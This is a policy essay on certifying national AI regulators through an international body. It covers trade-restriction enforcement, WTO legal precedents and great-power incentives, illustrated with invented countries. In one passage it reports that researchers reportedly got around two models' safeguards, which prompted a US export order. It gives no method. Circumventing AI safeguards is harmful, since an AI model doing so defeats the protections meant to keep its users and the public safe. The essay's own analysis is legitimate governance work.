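International law allows such inferences within limits. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it had known about the mines, but that Britain could rely on indirect evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on that stretch of coast, and the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines there without Albania's knowledge.

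By the same reasoning, an unlicensed run in a data centre that the Authority visited every week would suggest that the Authority knew about it, while a run in one it had never heard of would suggest only that the Authority was weak. The weekly visits would help Estmark on an auditor's checklist, but they would also strengthen the case against it in court.

A certifier would struggle to investigate such a suspicion, because the firewall keeps its auditors away from Corvane and the officials under suspicion control the evidence. The certifier could still decertify Estmark for the failures it could document, without deciding whether they were deliberate. To prove that the government was complicit, investigators would need to question Corvane's staff and examine its computers. The 2023 design doesn't give the IAIO that power unless the state has asked it to monitor companies.

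## How trade restrictions would enforce the certificate

Once Estmark has failed certification, other governments have to apply the pressure, and Trager and colleagues describe two ways to do it. States can refuse to import AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain is certified, and they can block exports of chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states.

These measures affect different countries. An import ban hurts Estmark because Corvane sells abroad. It would hardly affect a country that exports no AI, but losing access to the chips and models it buys would hurt that country. A state that makes its own chips and sells its AI mostly at home could ignore both measures.

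### The basic and strong versions

Under the basic version, the IAIO publishes its list of certified states, and each government decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones. Estmark could hold a certificate and still buy AI from anyone, including suppliers in uncertified states.

After some lead time, the strong version would require a state to write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. If Estmark kept buying from uncertified states, it would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues expect this version to need more political will at the start. They point out that some maritime rules overseen by the IMO already require states to enforce them through domestic law, and that this has worked well.

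The strong version is meant to solve a free-rider problem. If a government stops its companies from buying Corvane's model, those companies have to pay more for another one, but every country benefits if Estmark then improves its regulator. Each government would therefore prefer to let others do the restricting. Trager and colleagues argue that the strong version reverses this, because states would need to act together to avoid enforcement. Their argument rests on four premises:

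1. A state that does not restrict trade with uncertified states will lose its own certificate.
2. The remaining members will then restrict trade with that state.
3. Those restrictions will cost the state more than it saved by not enforcing.
4. No state can escape the duty alone, because changing the rule takes agreement among many.

The certifier may be unwilling to withdraw certificates if many members neglect their customs checks at once, as the IMO was with its white list. It would also have to notice the neglect, since a state can pass an import ban and then exempt nearly everyone from it, much as the US Treasury exempted nearly all companies from reporting their owners. Under the strong version, auditors would need to examine Estmark's customs service as well as its AI Authority.

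It is more plausible that the other members would restrict trade once a state had lost its certificate, since their laws could refer to the IAIO's list and impose the restrictions as soon as the list changed. A government can spare an ally from ordinary sanctions by doing nothing, but here it would have to amend a law or grant an exemption, and other members would see it. The strength of this enforcement would depend largely on how freely those laws let ministers grant exemptions.

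The fourth premise is only half true, because changing the rule might take a majority but any state can leave by itself. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, the strong agreement might shrink to the basic one or collapse, and that a few large markets could cause this by leaving. Whether a state would want to leave depends on the third premise, which is easiest to test with numbers.

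### What joining is worth

Suppose that foreign trade in AI, counting both exports and imports, is worth 100 a year to Estmark, and that an adequate regulator costs it 20. Suppose also that trade between certified and uncertified states stops in both directions, because members withhold exports too or outsiders retaliate. Let *s* be the share of the foreign market inside the scheme.

If Estmark stays out, it trades only with other outsiders and gets 100(1 − *s*). If it joins the strong version, it trades only with members and gets 100*s* − 20. The gain from joining is therefore 200*s* − 120, which is positive only when *s* is above 60 per cent.

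| Share of the market inside | Estmark stays out | Estmark joins, strong version | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| 45% | 55 | 25 | −30 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Under the basic version, Estmark could get a certificate and still trade with everyone. This is worth 80 to Estmark whatever the others do, so joining would be the better choice once 20 per cent of the market refused uncertified products. But no government has to refuse them, and each one that does gives up trade, so the basic version is easier to join but may have very little force.

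The scheme is most fragile when it has only just become worth joining. Suppose the strong version covers 70 per cent of the market, and Estmark has joined. If a country with 25 per cent leaves, the share falls to 45. Estmark would then get 25 inside and 55 outside, so it leaves too. Each departure gives the next member a stronger reason to go. If the scheme had covered the whole market before the large country left, 75 per cent would have remained, and Estmark would still have been 30 better off inside.

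The largest states may also need the certificate least. If a country sells most of its AI at home, foreign trade might be worth only 30 to it. With the same regulatory cost of 20, it would profit from joining only if countries making up 83 per cent of the foreign market were members. The example leaves out the value of safety itself, which might persuade a government to join at a commercial loss.

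### Getting past the tipping point

This arithmetic is a simple version of a model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. In the model, members contribute to a public good and put tariffs on countries that don't. If outsiders can retaliate, a country can gain by joining only if more than half of the other countries have joined. A country that has no idea what the others will do is therefore safer outside, even though all would be better off inside. William Nordhaus's earlier proposal for a "climate club" assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg consider a promise not to retaliate hard to believe.

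They tested the model on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. When trade was valuable, a player who cooperated earned 2, 7, 12, 17 or 22 tokens, depending on whether none, one, two, three or four of the others also cooperated. A player who refused earned 17, 16, 15, 14 or 13 in the same cases. So cooperating earned more than refusing only if at least three others cooperated. When trade was less valuable, it earned more only if all four others did.

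In one set of groups, any single player could impose the link between trade and the public good on everyone. When trade was valuable, 19 of 20 groups tried this and 15 of them cooperated. When trade was less valuable, all 20 tried it and fewer than half cooperated. Groups that failed rarely recovered. In another set, the link took effect only if the number of players who voted for it was enough to pass the tipping point, and those players then had to cooperate. Even when trade was less valuable, three-quarters of these groups adopted the link and did well. A group that voted it down lost little and could try again.

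The IAIO's founders could copy that second rule. States would sign the strong version early, but nobody would have to restrict trade until the signatories held, say, 70 per cent of the world market. A small founding group could use the basic version until then, because it would lose most of its trade under the strong one.

The experiment cannot show what a very large country would do, because all five players were identical. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two different groups of countries and found that threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Cirone and Urpelainen (2013), in *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy*, found that sanctions can impede cooperation because they make it cheaper for a country to regulate alone. Barrett also warns,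 in an article on climate treaties, that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A restriction that would seriously hurt a large economy would usually hurt its trading partners too, which gives its government reason to doubt the threat.

### Two treaties that restrict trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as CFCs, once used in refrigerators and spray cans. *Article 4*, the treaty's trade rules as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and those that didn't object to the list had to ban imports of the listed products from non-members.

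A non-member could keep its trade if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. This exception is close to jurisdictional certification because it depends on what a state does rather than whether it has joined. But the members would mainly judge whether the state had cut its use of the chemicals, which is easier to measure than the quality of a regulator.

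The trade rules seem to have led countries to join the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that the rules caused early adoption by some countries to lead others to adopt the treaty. Industry also found substitutes for CFCs, so complying was less demanding than it first appeared. A later amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, has a trade measure that depends on enough countries taking part, according to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a reprint of an article by Barrett and colleagues.

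The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) goes further in judging national law. Each member must pass legislation and name two authorities, one to issue trade permits and one to give scientific advice, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025). The treaty's secretariat checks whether the law meets four requirements: naming the authorities, prohibiting illegal trade, punishing it, and allowing officials to confiscate what they seize. CITES (2025) puts a country in Category 1 if its law generally meets all four, Category 2 if it meets one to three, and Category 3 if it meets none.

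The treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that members suspend trade with a country. Each importing government then decides whether to comply, much as it would under the basic version of the IAIO. In February 2025, half a century after the treaty took effect, the committee was still proposing to draft guidance on the scope of these recommendations (CITES).

The ratings cover only technical compliance, so a country could be in Category 1 while its customs officers took bribes. They also change slowly. Bahrain joined in 2012 and adopted a law in March 2021. The secretariat analysed the law in July 2023 and asked for clarifications, and Bahrain was still in Category 2 in February 2025. If an AI certifier worked at that speed under the strong version, a country could lose years of trade after fixing its law.

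### Whether penalties make treaties work

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements enforced through trade are the most likely to succeed, but the review supports a narrower claim. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the review gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties in six policy areas. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

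Treaties about trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to, with or without enforcement mechanisms. Treaties in the other five areas, including security and the environment, had no measurable effect overall, but they did better if they provided for penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

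An AI safety agreement would probably belong with the security and environmental treaties, even if it used trade restrictions as a penalty. The review therefore gives some support for adding a penalty, but it did not test whether trade restrictions work better than other penalties. It also gives reason to doubt that a certifier would be effective if it only audited states and published the results, although aviation audits and FATF's lists have changed national laws when airlines or banks stood to lose business.

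The evidence on penalties is only correlational. Governments may agree to penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. The review also found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects. This would favour a small founding group for the IAIO, provided its members had large markets.

### What a customs officer could check

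AI is harder to find in a shipment than the wildlife that CITES officials look for. The 2023 report also describes its import rule in more than one way. In one place, the rule covers AI products and requires every jurisdiction in their supply chain to be certified. In another, it covers any product developed with AI and requires only that the AI was trained in a certified jurisdiction. The difference matters a great deal in practice, even if world trade law allows both versions.

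Suppose a carmaker in a certified country uses Corvane's model to design a lighter bracket after Estmark has lost its certificate. Nothing in the finished bracket shows which model designed it. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar problem with products made using CFCs but no longer containing any. In 1993 they concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that restricting imports of these products was not feasible at that stage.

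The carmaker could ask its suppliers to declare which models they used. But if it has 1,000 suppliers, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of having avoided uncertified AI, the chance that all of them did is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A ban would also do little for safety, since where the model was trained doesn't make the bracket any more dangerous. Its only purpose would be to put pressure on Estmark, and the cost to carmakers seems far too high for that.

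If the car has Corvane's model running in its dashboard, however, inspectors could demand a list of the car's software and compare the model's files with those of known models. Trager and colleagues mention new standards for recording where a digital file came from and whether anyone has altered it. An importing state could refuse any product that contains an AI model without such a record, so the manufacturer would have to prove the model's origin.

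Most customers would use Corvane's model by sending questions over the internet to a data centre in Estmark. Customs officers would have nothing to stop, so the importing state would have to forbid its companies to sell or buy the service and its banks to process the payments. A determined individual could get around these bans, and so could a software company that passed its customers' questions to Corvane under its own brand, unless the law made it disclose its suppliers. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. But large companies have lawyers and auditors, and would mostly obey. Corvane probably earns most of its foreign income from them, so their compliance might be enough to put pressure on Estmark, but it would not keep the model away from criminals.

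If Corvane instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and keep a copy. Importing states could stop companies from offering services based on the model, but they could not recall the copies. They also couldn't put much pressure on Corvane by banning a product it gives away. The certificate would be most useful before publication, if it gave Estmark a reason to make sure the AI Authority tested the model first. Restrictions after a failure would fall on Estmark's other AI exports.

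Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, makes the rule hard to word. If a company in a certified country distilled Corvane's model, the new model would meet a rule that covered only where it was trained, but break one that covered the whole supply chain. The breach might be impossible to prove, because Corvane's answers look like any other text. The company might not even know about it, since its training data could include web pages that other people wrote with Corvane's help. A strict rule could therefore disqualify almost every model on the market. It would make more sense for the company's own regulator to test the new model and decide whether it is safe.

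A company in an uncertified country could also distil a model from one made in a certified country, and so recover some of the capability that export restrictions were meant to deny it. Exporting states could prevent this only by limiting who may use their models.

### Refusing chips and models

Exports of advanced chips are easier to control because few companies can make such chips. Belfield estimated in 2024 that many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the civilian goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of nuclear exporters, had between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

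Trager and colleagues suggest learning from that group and from similar ones for missiles, chemicals and conventional arms. Members of these groups share information about sensitive exports and try to stop a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. The groups also have experience with ordinary goods that have dangerous uses, such as laboratory equipment, which is useful because most AI chips are used for harmless work.

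The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly because it fears their military use. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Neither the restriction nor the exception depended on how well China regulates AI companies. Trager and colleagues expect such considerations to remain, so a certificate would be necessary for importing sensitive technology but not sufficient. This greatly weakens the incentive to seek certification, because a government that expects to be refused chips whatever the auditors find has no reason to admit them in order to get chips.

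In June 2026 the United States showed that it could also cut off access to models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company concluded it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

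The order may not have been lawful. The government relied on its powers over exports, but when somebody abroad uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Rasser reports that the legal question is unsettled and that one of Anthropic's customers has sued.

Whatever the courts decide, the order is a warning for the IAIO's design because it did not distinguish between countries with good regulators and countries with none. A certificate would not have protected any of them. To reward certified states, an exporter would need a way to cut off some foreign users and keep serving the rest.

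At the G7 summit in Evian that month, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom reportedly proposed a similar arrangement, with faster licences for companies in countries allied with the United States that met agreed standards on security and data protection (Shah, 2026, *G7 Proposes AI Trusted Partner Tier*). The United States refused a binding agreement and preferred to negotiate with each country separately. These details are uncertain because Shah is a business consultant and his account of the legal basis for the June order conflicts with Rasser's.

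Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models under published procedures, and wants the United States and its allies to eventually recognise each other's reviews. That would make American decisions more predictable, but the US government would still control them. An IAIO certificate would be worth having only if exporting states promised in advance to supply its holders and spelled out any exceptions.

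## Whether trade law allows the restrictions

Banning Corvane's products because Estmark has no certificate would normally break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which bind most countries. The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids import and export bans and requires members to treat similar products from all other members alike. If Estmark is a WTO member and complains, the importing state must show that an exception covers its ban.

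### The legal case in the 2023 report

Trager and colleagues argue in a short appendix that the restrictions would probably be lawful. They start with the general exceptions, which let a state restrict trade where this is necessary to protect life or health. The opening proviso, or chapeau, forbids the state to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to use safety as a disguise for protecting its own industry. Restrictions under these exceptions usually concern the final product, but Trager and colleagues think they can arguably also concern how a company makes it. Restrictions based on IAIO certificates would need an even broader reading of the exceptions, because the certificates concern how well a government supervises the company.

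Trade law's security exceptions let a state do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also lets states set technical requirements for safety, national security and the prevention of deception. The agreement relies heavily on international standards, which Trager and colleagues suggest the IAIO could write. A safety rule that follows an international standard is easier to defend because a WTO panel will presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily.

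A restriction may also have to pass a "necessity test", in which a panel of trade judges weighs four factors. The table shows how they apply to two cars, one with Corvane's model running in its dashboard and one with a bracket that the model helped to design.

| What the panel weighs | Model in the dashboard | Bracket designed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the public interest | High, if the model could endanger people | High in principle, but the bracket is no more dangerous than any other |
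| Contribution to protecting it | Keeps a poorly supervised model off the roads | Only puts pressure on Estmark |
| How much trade the ban restricts | Products that contain the model | Potentially most manufactured goods |
| Whether a milder measure is available | Testing the model before sale, if the importer can | Ordinary safety tests on the bracket |

Trager and colleagues are confident that the interest at stake is important, and they expect trade law to allow the restrictions if they reduce the risks from AI. That seems right for the dashboard but doubtful for the bracket.

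The importing state would also need evidence that certification is linked to safety. In the earlier invented example of 40 audited states, regulators caught about 67 per cent of breaches in states that passed and about 37 per cent in states that failed. If every state had the same number of breaches, those that passed would have about half as many undetected breaches as those that failed. A real difference of that size would help to justify a ban.

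### Shrimp and sea turtles

The closest precedent is a dispute over a United States ban on shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers accidentally kill sea turtles, and a turtle excluder device lets the turtles escape from the net. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the shrimp came from a country it had certified. Some countries qualified because their fishing posed no threat to turtles. The others needed a regulatory programme and a rate of accidental capture comparable to those of the United States, and they had to enforce the programme credibly. The United States was therefore running a form of jurisdictional certification by itself. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the ban.

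In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, accepted the law's purpose and general design under the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. That exception requires only that a measure relate to conservation. An AI ban would probably need the exception for protecting life and health, which is stricter because it requires that a measure be necessary. The IAIO's members would therefore have more to prove at this stage than the United States did.

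The United States lost because of how it applied the law. Officials certified a country only if its programme was essentially the same as the American one. In practice, they checked whether the programme required excluder devices and ignored any other measures to protect turtles. The Appellate Body objected that this approach did not allow officials to consider whether the programme suited conditions in the exporting country.

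American officials had also treated exporters unequally. They negotiated a treaty to protect turtles with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to reach one with the four countries that complained. Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean got three years to adopt the devices, along with more technical help, while everyone else got four months. The United States pointed out that one of its courts had set the short deadline, but the Appellate Body replied that a state is also responsible for what its courts do.

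The procedure was poor as well. A country had no formal chance to answer objections before the decision, and no appeal afterwards. Rejected countries, including Australia, received no notice or reasons, and had to find out from their absence from a published list. The 2023 design for the IAIO has no appeal either. An importing state that relied on the IAIO's decisions would probably have to defend their fairness as if it had made the decisions itself.

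The United States kept the law but rewrote the guidelines for applying it. A country could now qualify without excluder devices if its programme was comparably effective, and officials had to take local fishing conditions into account. If a country seemed unlikely to qualify, officials had to explain why, suggest what it could do and invite more information. The United States also joined serious talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

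Malaysia challenged the new scheme and lost. In the second ruling, *United States* (2001), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a country may make market access depend on whether the exporting country has a programme of comparable effectiveness. Malaysia had argued that the United States must conclude an agreement before it could keep the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that would have let any country at the talks veto the ban by refusing to sign. It required the United States to make comparable efforts to negotiate with different groups of countries, and approved the ban only while those efforts remained serious and in good faith.

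This is a reason for the IAIO to judge whether a country's oversight works rather than demand particular laws. If a certifier rejected Japan for relying on ministries' guidance instead of a statute, without checking whether the guidance worked, it would repeat the mistake of the officials who looked only for excluder devices. The founders would also have to offer all exporting countries serious talks, similar deadlines and similar help. Estmark could not block the scheme by refusing to join, but it would have a good case if the founders never invited it to the talks.

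The Appellate Body criticised the United States for writing its scheme's rules, running the process and deciding every application alone. If many governments shared those tasks through the IAIO, its certificate would look less like one country's policy imposed on others.

### A careful company in an uncertified state

Suppose Estmark has a second AI company, Ostrel. It pays outside experts to test its models and stops a project when they find a serious danger, although the AI Authority would never notice if Ostrel carried on. When Estmark loses its certificate, Ostrel loses the same markets as Corvane.

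Some shrimp fishers were in Ostrel's position. During the first case, the United States turned away shrimp from the waters of uncertified countries, even when the boats had used approved excluder devices. The Appellate Body found this difficult to reconcile with protecting turtles and suggested that the United States cared more about making other governments adopt its rules. The IAIO's trade restrictions would openly have that purpose.

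The revised guidelines let in shrimp caught with the devices even if the exporting country had no certificate. A US court ruled that this exemption broke the American statute, but the guidelines stayed in force, and the Appellate Body judged the scheme with the exemption included. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the scheme would have been lawful without it. So the IAIO's members may not strictly need an exemption for companies like Ostrel, but a ban without one would be much harder to defend.

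An importer could reply, with good reason, that supervision by a competent regulator is part of what makes an AI model safe enough to buy, and that Ostrel's own assurances cannot replace it. An inspector can check whether a shrimp boat's net has an approved device, and if it does, the boat's nationality makes no difference to the turtles. Nobody can inspect an AI model with similar certainty, and even the best current audits cannot rule out that a company has deceived the auditor.

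That reply fails if Ostrel finds a competent regulator in another country. Ostrel could train its models in a certified country, under that country's regulator, and one version of the 2023 import rule would already admit models trained this way. It could also invite a certified state's inspectors to its offices in Estmark, if Estmark let them in. Either way, Ostrel would have to show its secrets to a foreign government, which the firewall is meant to prevent. Some companies would refuse, but giving them the choice is fairer.

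An exemption would also weaken the pressure on Estmark. If Corvane earns 60% of the country's AI export revenue and Ostrel earns the other 40%, exempting Ostrel cuts the threatened loss by 40%. Importing states might resist an exemption for that reason, but saying so would mean admitting to a panel that they were excluding safe products to change Estmark's laws.

Without an exemption, Ostrel has little recourse. Only governments can bring a case to the WTO, so Ostrel would depend on the government whose failure had shut it out of the market.

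Under the strong version of the IAIO, Estmark could have an excellent AI regulator and still lose its certificate because it kept buying AI from uncertified countries. Its own models would be as safe as before, so an importing country could hardly claim that banning them protected anyone's health. The importing country would have to show that unsafe foreign models were reaching its market through Estmark's products, or that the scheme would collapse without the penalty. The first claim would need evidence about particular products, and a panel might see the second as an admission that the ban served to enforce the scheme.

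### How far the security exception reaches

A state that could invoke the security exception would avoid most of these difficulties, because that exception has no chapeau. It covers three situations: trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in goods meant to supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers action a state must take under the UN Charter, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

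The wording lets a state take action "which it considers necessary", and governments long disagreed about whether this left the judgement entirely to the state. A panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that its security was at stake and that the panel had no power to examine the matter further. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) includes the text of the ruling.

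The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict or the danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences alone were not enough. The drafting history supported the panel, since an American delegate had warned in 1947 that a broad exception "would permit anything under the sun". Russia still won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine amounted to an emergency.

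AI safety could easily count as an essential security interest. According to Opinio Juris' *Walking on Thin Ice* (2023), the panel's definition included protecting the population from external threats. But the state must also be in one of the listed situations, and a weak regulator in Estmark is not an emergency in international relations. An attack by one of Estmark's models on a neighbour's power grid might create one, but certificates are supposed to work before any such attack. The military clause could cover chips bound for a foreign army, but it fits the IAIO poorly because the IAIO deals with civilian AI.

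Later panels have kept the exception narrow. In 2020 a panel accepted part of Saudi Arabia's defence in a dispute with Qatar over intellectual property, but the two countries ended the case before the WTO adopted the panel's report. In December 2022 panels rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, as Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs* reported. Another panel ruled against an American requirement to mark Hong Kong goods as Chinese. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* records that the United States appealed.

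The United States does not accept these rulings. According to *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024), it holds that the exception is wholly self-judging, so no panel may review a measure taken under it. If the United States joined the IAIO's scheme, it could call any restriction a security measure and refuse to argue about the Shrimp-Turtle ruling, necessity or Ostrel.

### Whether AI is a good or a service

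The treaty that applies depends on how the model reaches the customer. Chips are goods, and so is a car with a model in its dashboard. Answering customers' questions from a data centre in Estmark looks like a service, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A model that customers download is harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether a digital file is a good or a service.

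Under GATS, a state has to open only the markets it has promised to open, so a state that had made no relevant promise could shut out all foreign AI services. But it still could not normally favour one member's services over similar services from another, as the certification scheme would require. It would therefore need an exception, and GATS has exceptions for health and security much like those for goods.

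The technical barriers agreement, however, covers only goods, so it would not support the IAIO's standards when Corvane sells access over the internet. Even for goods, the agreement may not apply, because it deals with a product's characteristics and related production methods, whereas the certificate is a judgment about a government agency. This part of the 2023 argument seems weaker than Trager and colleagues suggest.

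They acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI, but assume that it does, partly because the Appellate Body has applied old promises to new technology. In a case about publications and audiovisual products, it read China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings as including music sent electronically. Many governments made promises about computer services in the 1990s, and a panel could read those as including AI.

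### A standard written by a club

A WTO panel might not accept a standard set by a small founding group as international. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that a body can set international standards only if its membership is open to at least all WTO members. An agreement on protecting dolphins failed this test because new countries could join only by invitation.

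The IAIO's founders would have a reasonable case if any state could join and help set and revise the standards, but they would probably lose if they chose whom to admit. Their restrictions could still be lawful, but each importing state would have to prove that its own ban was necessary, because it could not rely on the presumption. Trager and colleagues expect a club to act faster but to have less legitimacy with outsiders, who would then be less likely to follow its standards. A founding group that negotiated only with friendly states could also repeat what the United States did with the turtle treaty.

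### What a ruling would be worth

Winning at the WTO might gain Estmark very little. Pahis (2024) explains in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* that the Appellate Body has not heard an appeal since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". Because nobody is there to hear the case, the panel's ruling never becomes binding.

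On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd time the group had tried, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, saying the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. Earlier that year, participants told Third World Network that the United States did not think even a reformed dispute system would be viable.

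Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The United States does not take part. India has also stayed out, arguing that a successful substitute would remove the pressure on the United States to restore the Appellate Body, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. Indonesia declined the EU's invitation to use arbitration and instead appealed to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

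The value of a ruling would therefore depend on who had banned Corvane's products. If Estmark and the EU both belonged to the arrangement, Estmark could get a final decision against an EU ban. Against a US ban, it could win before a panel and then wait indefinitely for a final decision. The South Centre (2026) describes how this has already happened in another field. A panel found that tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases.

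Panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as authoritative, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, so the shrimp rulings still matter. An unfinished case can also help two governments bargain. China and Türkiye have had a panel's report on electric vehicles since July 2026 and have repeatedly delayed its adoption while they look for a settlement.

If bargaining failed, Estmark could retaliate with trade restrictions. It would normally need the WTO's permission, which it could not get while the appeal remained unheard, so retaliating would also break the rules. Some governments would retaliate anyway. The IAIO's members would then lose exports as well as imports, so the strong version is worth joining only if it covers much of the market.

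## Which states would accept being judged

Estmark might admit auditors to keep its foreign customers. The United States and China have much less to fear from losing theirs, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A certifier cannot audit a country that refuses it, so its value depends heavily on whether these two governments let it in.

### The great-power objection

Chatham House (2026), a research institute in London, argued in March that competition over AI makes coordination between governments close to impossible. The United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, and the institute expects progress to depend on a crisis. For a certifier, the objection goes like this:

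1. The American and Chinese regulators matter most, because companies in those countries build most of the strongest models.
2. Both governments can refuse an audit.
3. Other countries cannot cheaply cut off either of them.
4. If they joined, they would dominate the certifier and could block findings against themselves.
5. The certifier would therefore judge mostly the states whose regulators matter least.

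Few people would dispute that the United States and China matter most today. Suppose companies commit 100 serious breaches a year, 90 of them in those two countries. If a certifier got regulators in every other state to catch 70 per cent of breaches instead of 40, they would catch three more a year. American and Chinese regulators would catch more than three extra if they raised their own rate by only four percentage points. But the two countries' share of breaches could fall, because training a given model keeps getting cheaper and a company that dislikes supervision at home can build its next data centre abroad. A certifier that covered only smaller states could still leave such a company with fewer lax places to go.

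Both governments can refuse an audit, but they have let outsiders judge their regulators in other fields. ICAO has audited them, FATF has evaluated them, and both have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which governments review one another's reports on how they regulate nuclear power plants. They had clear reasons to accept. Their airlines need to land abroad, their banks need foreign partners, and an aviation audit reveals few secrets a rival would want. They have less to gain from an AI audit, which could also expose more of their secrets.

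The objection that a ban would hurt the country imposing it is strongest when the ban is complete. A country that refused all American and Chinese AI would deprive its own companies of most of the best models. It could instead refuse only new models, as the FAA refuses only new air services, but its companies would still fall behind as the old models aged.

A reward might work better. An American company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United Kingdom could face separate tests in each. If a certificate for the American regulator let the company skip most of those tests, the company would have a reason to lobby Washington to admit auditors, much as banks in countries on FATF's lists lobby for new laws. But the EU would have to give up some of its own checks and rely on an American regulator that does not yet exist.

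Whether the great powers would dominate depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose the board had 35 members, ten of them leading AI states in the reserved seats that Trager and colleagues suggest. The other 25 could decertify a state by simple majority even if all ten objected. If decertification required two-thirds, or 24 votes, the ten would need only two allies to block it. Barring states from voting on their own certificates would reduce large states' influence only a little, because they usually have allies on a board.

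A large state can also threaten to leave and take its money and experts with it. In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, which it had long helped to fund. FATF's treatment of the United States suggests that a certifier under such pressure could still publish a frank report, but without imposing a penalty. Congress, courts and foreign customers could use that report, but it would be much weaker than the conditional market access that the 2023 design relies on.

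### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

None of the main positions as of early December 2026 clearly calls for a certifier.

| Position | Backers | Who would be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Companies, and possibly states |
| Paris Declaration | Six countries and ten companies | Companies |
| Manchester Compact | United Kingdom | Companies |
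| Technology Stability Board | Canada | Unclear |
| UN framework within a year | UN Secretary-General | Unclear |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 37 other founding members | Nobody, going by its stated aims |
| US-led body that includes China | OpenAI | Unclear |
| No new oversight bodies | US government | Nobody |

The September call, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), comes closest to accepting outside judgment of states. It calls on UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI passes certain levels of capability. Stanciuc describes this as a body that would verify compliance, but the wording is weaker. An institution could enable verification by developing tests that governments then use themselves. The text also does not specify whose compliance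 would be verified. Its demands on companies are much clearer. They would face mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts.

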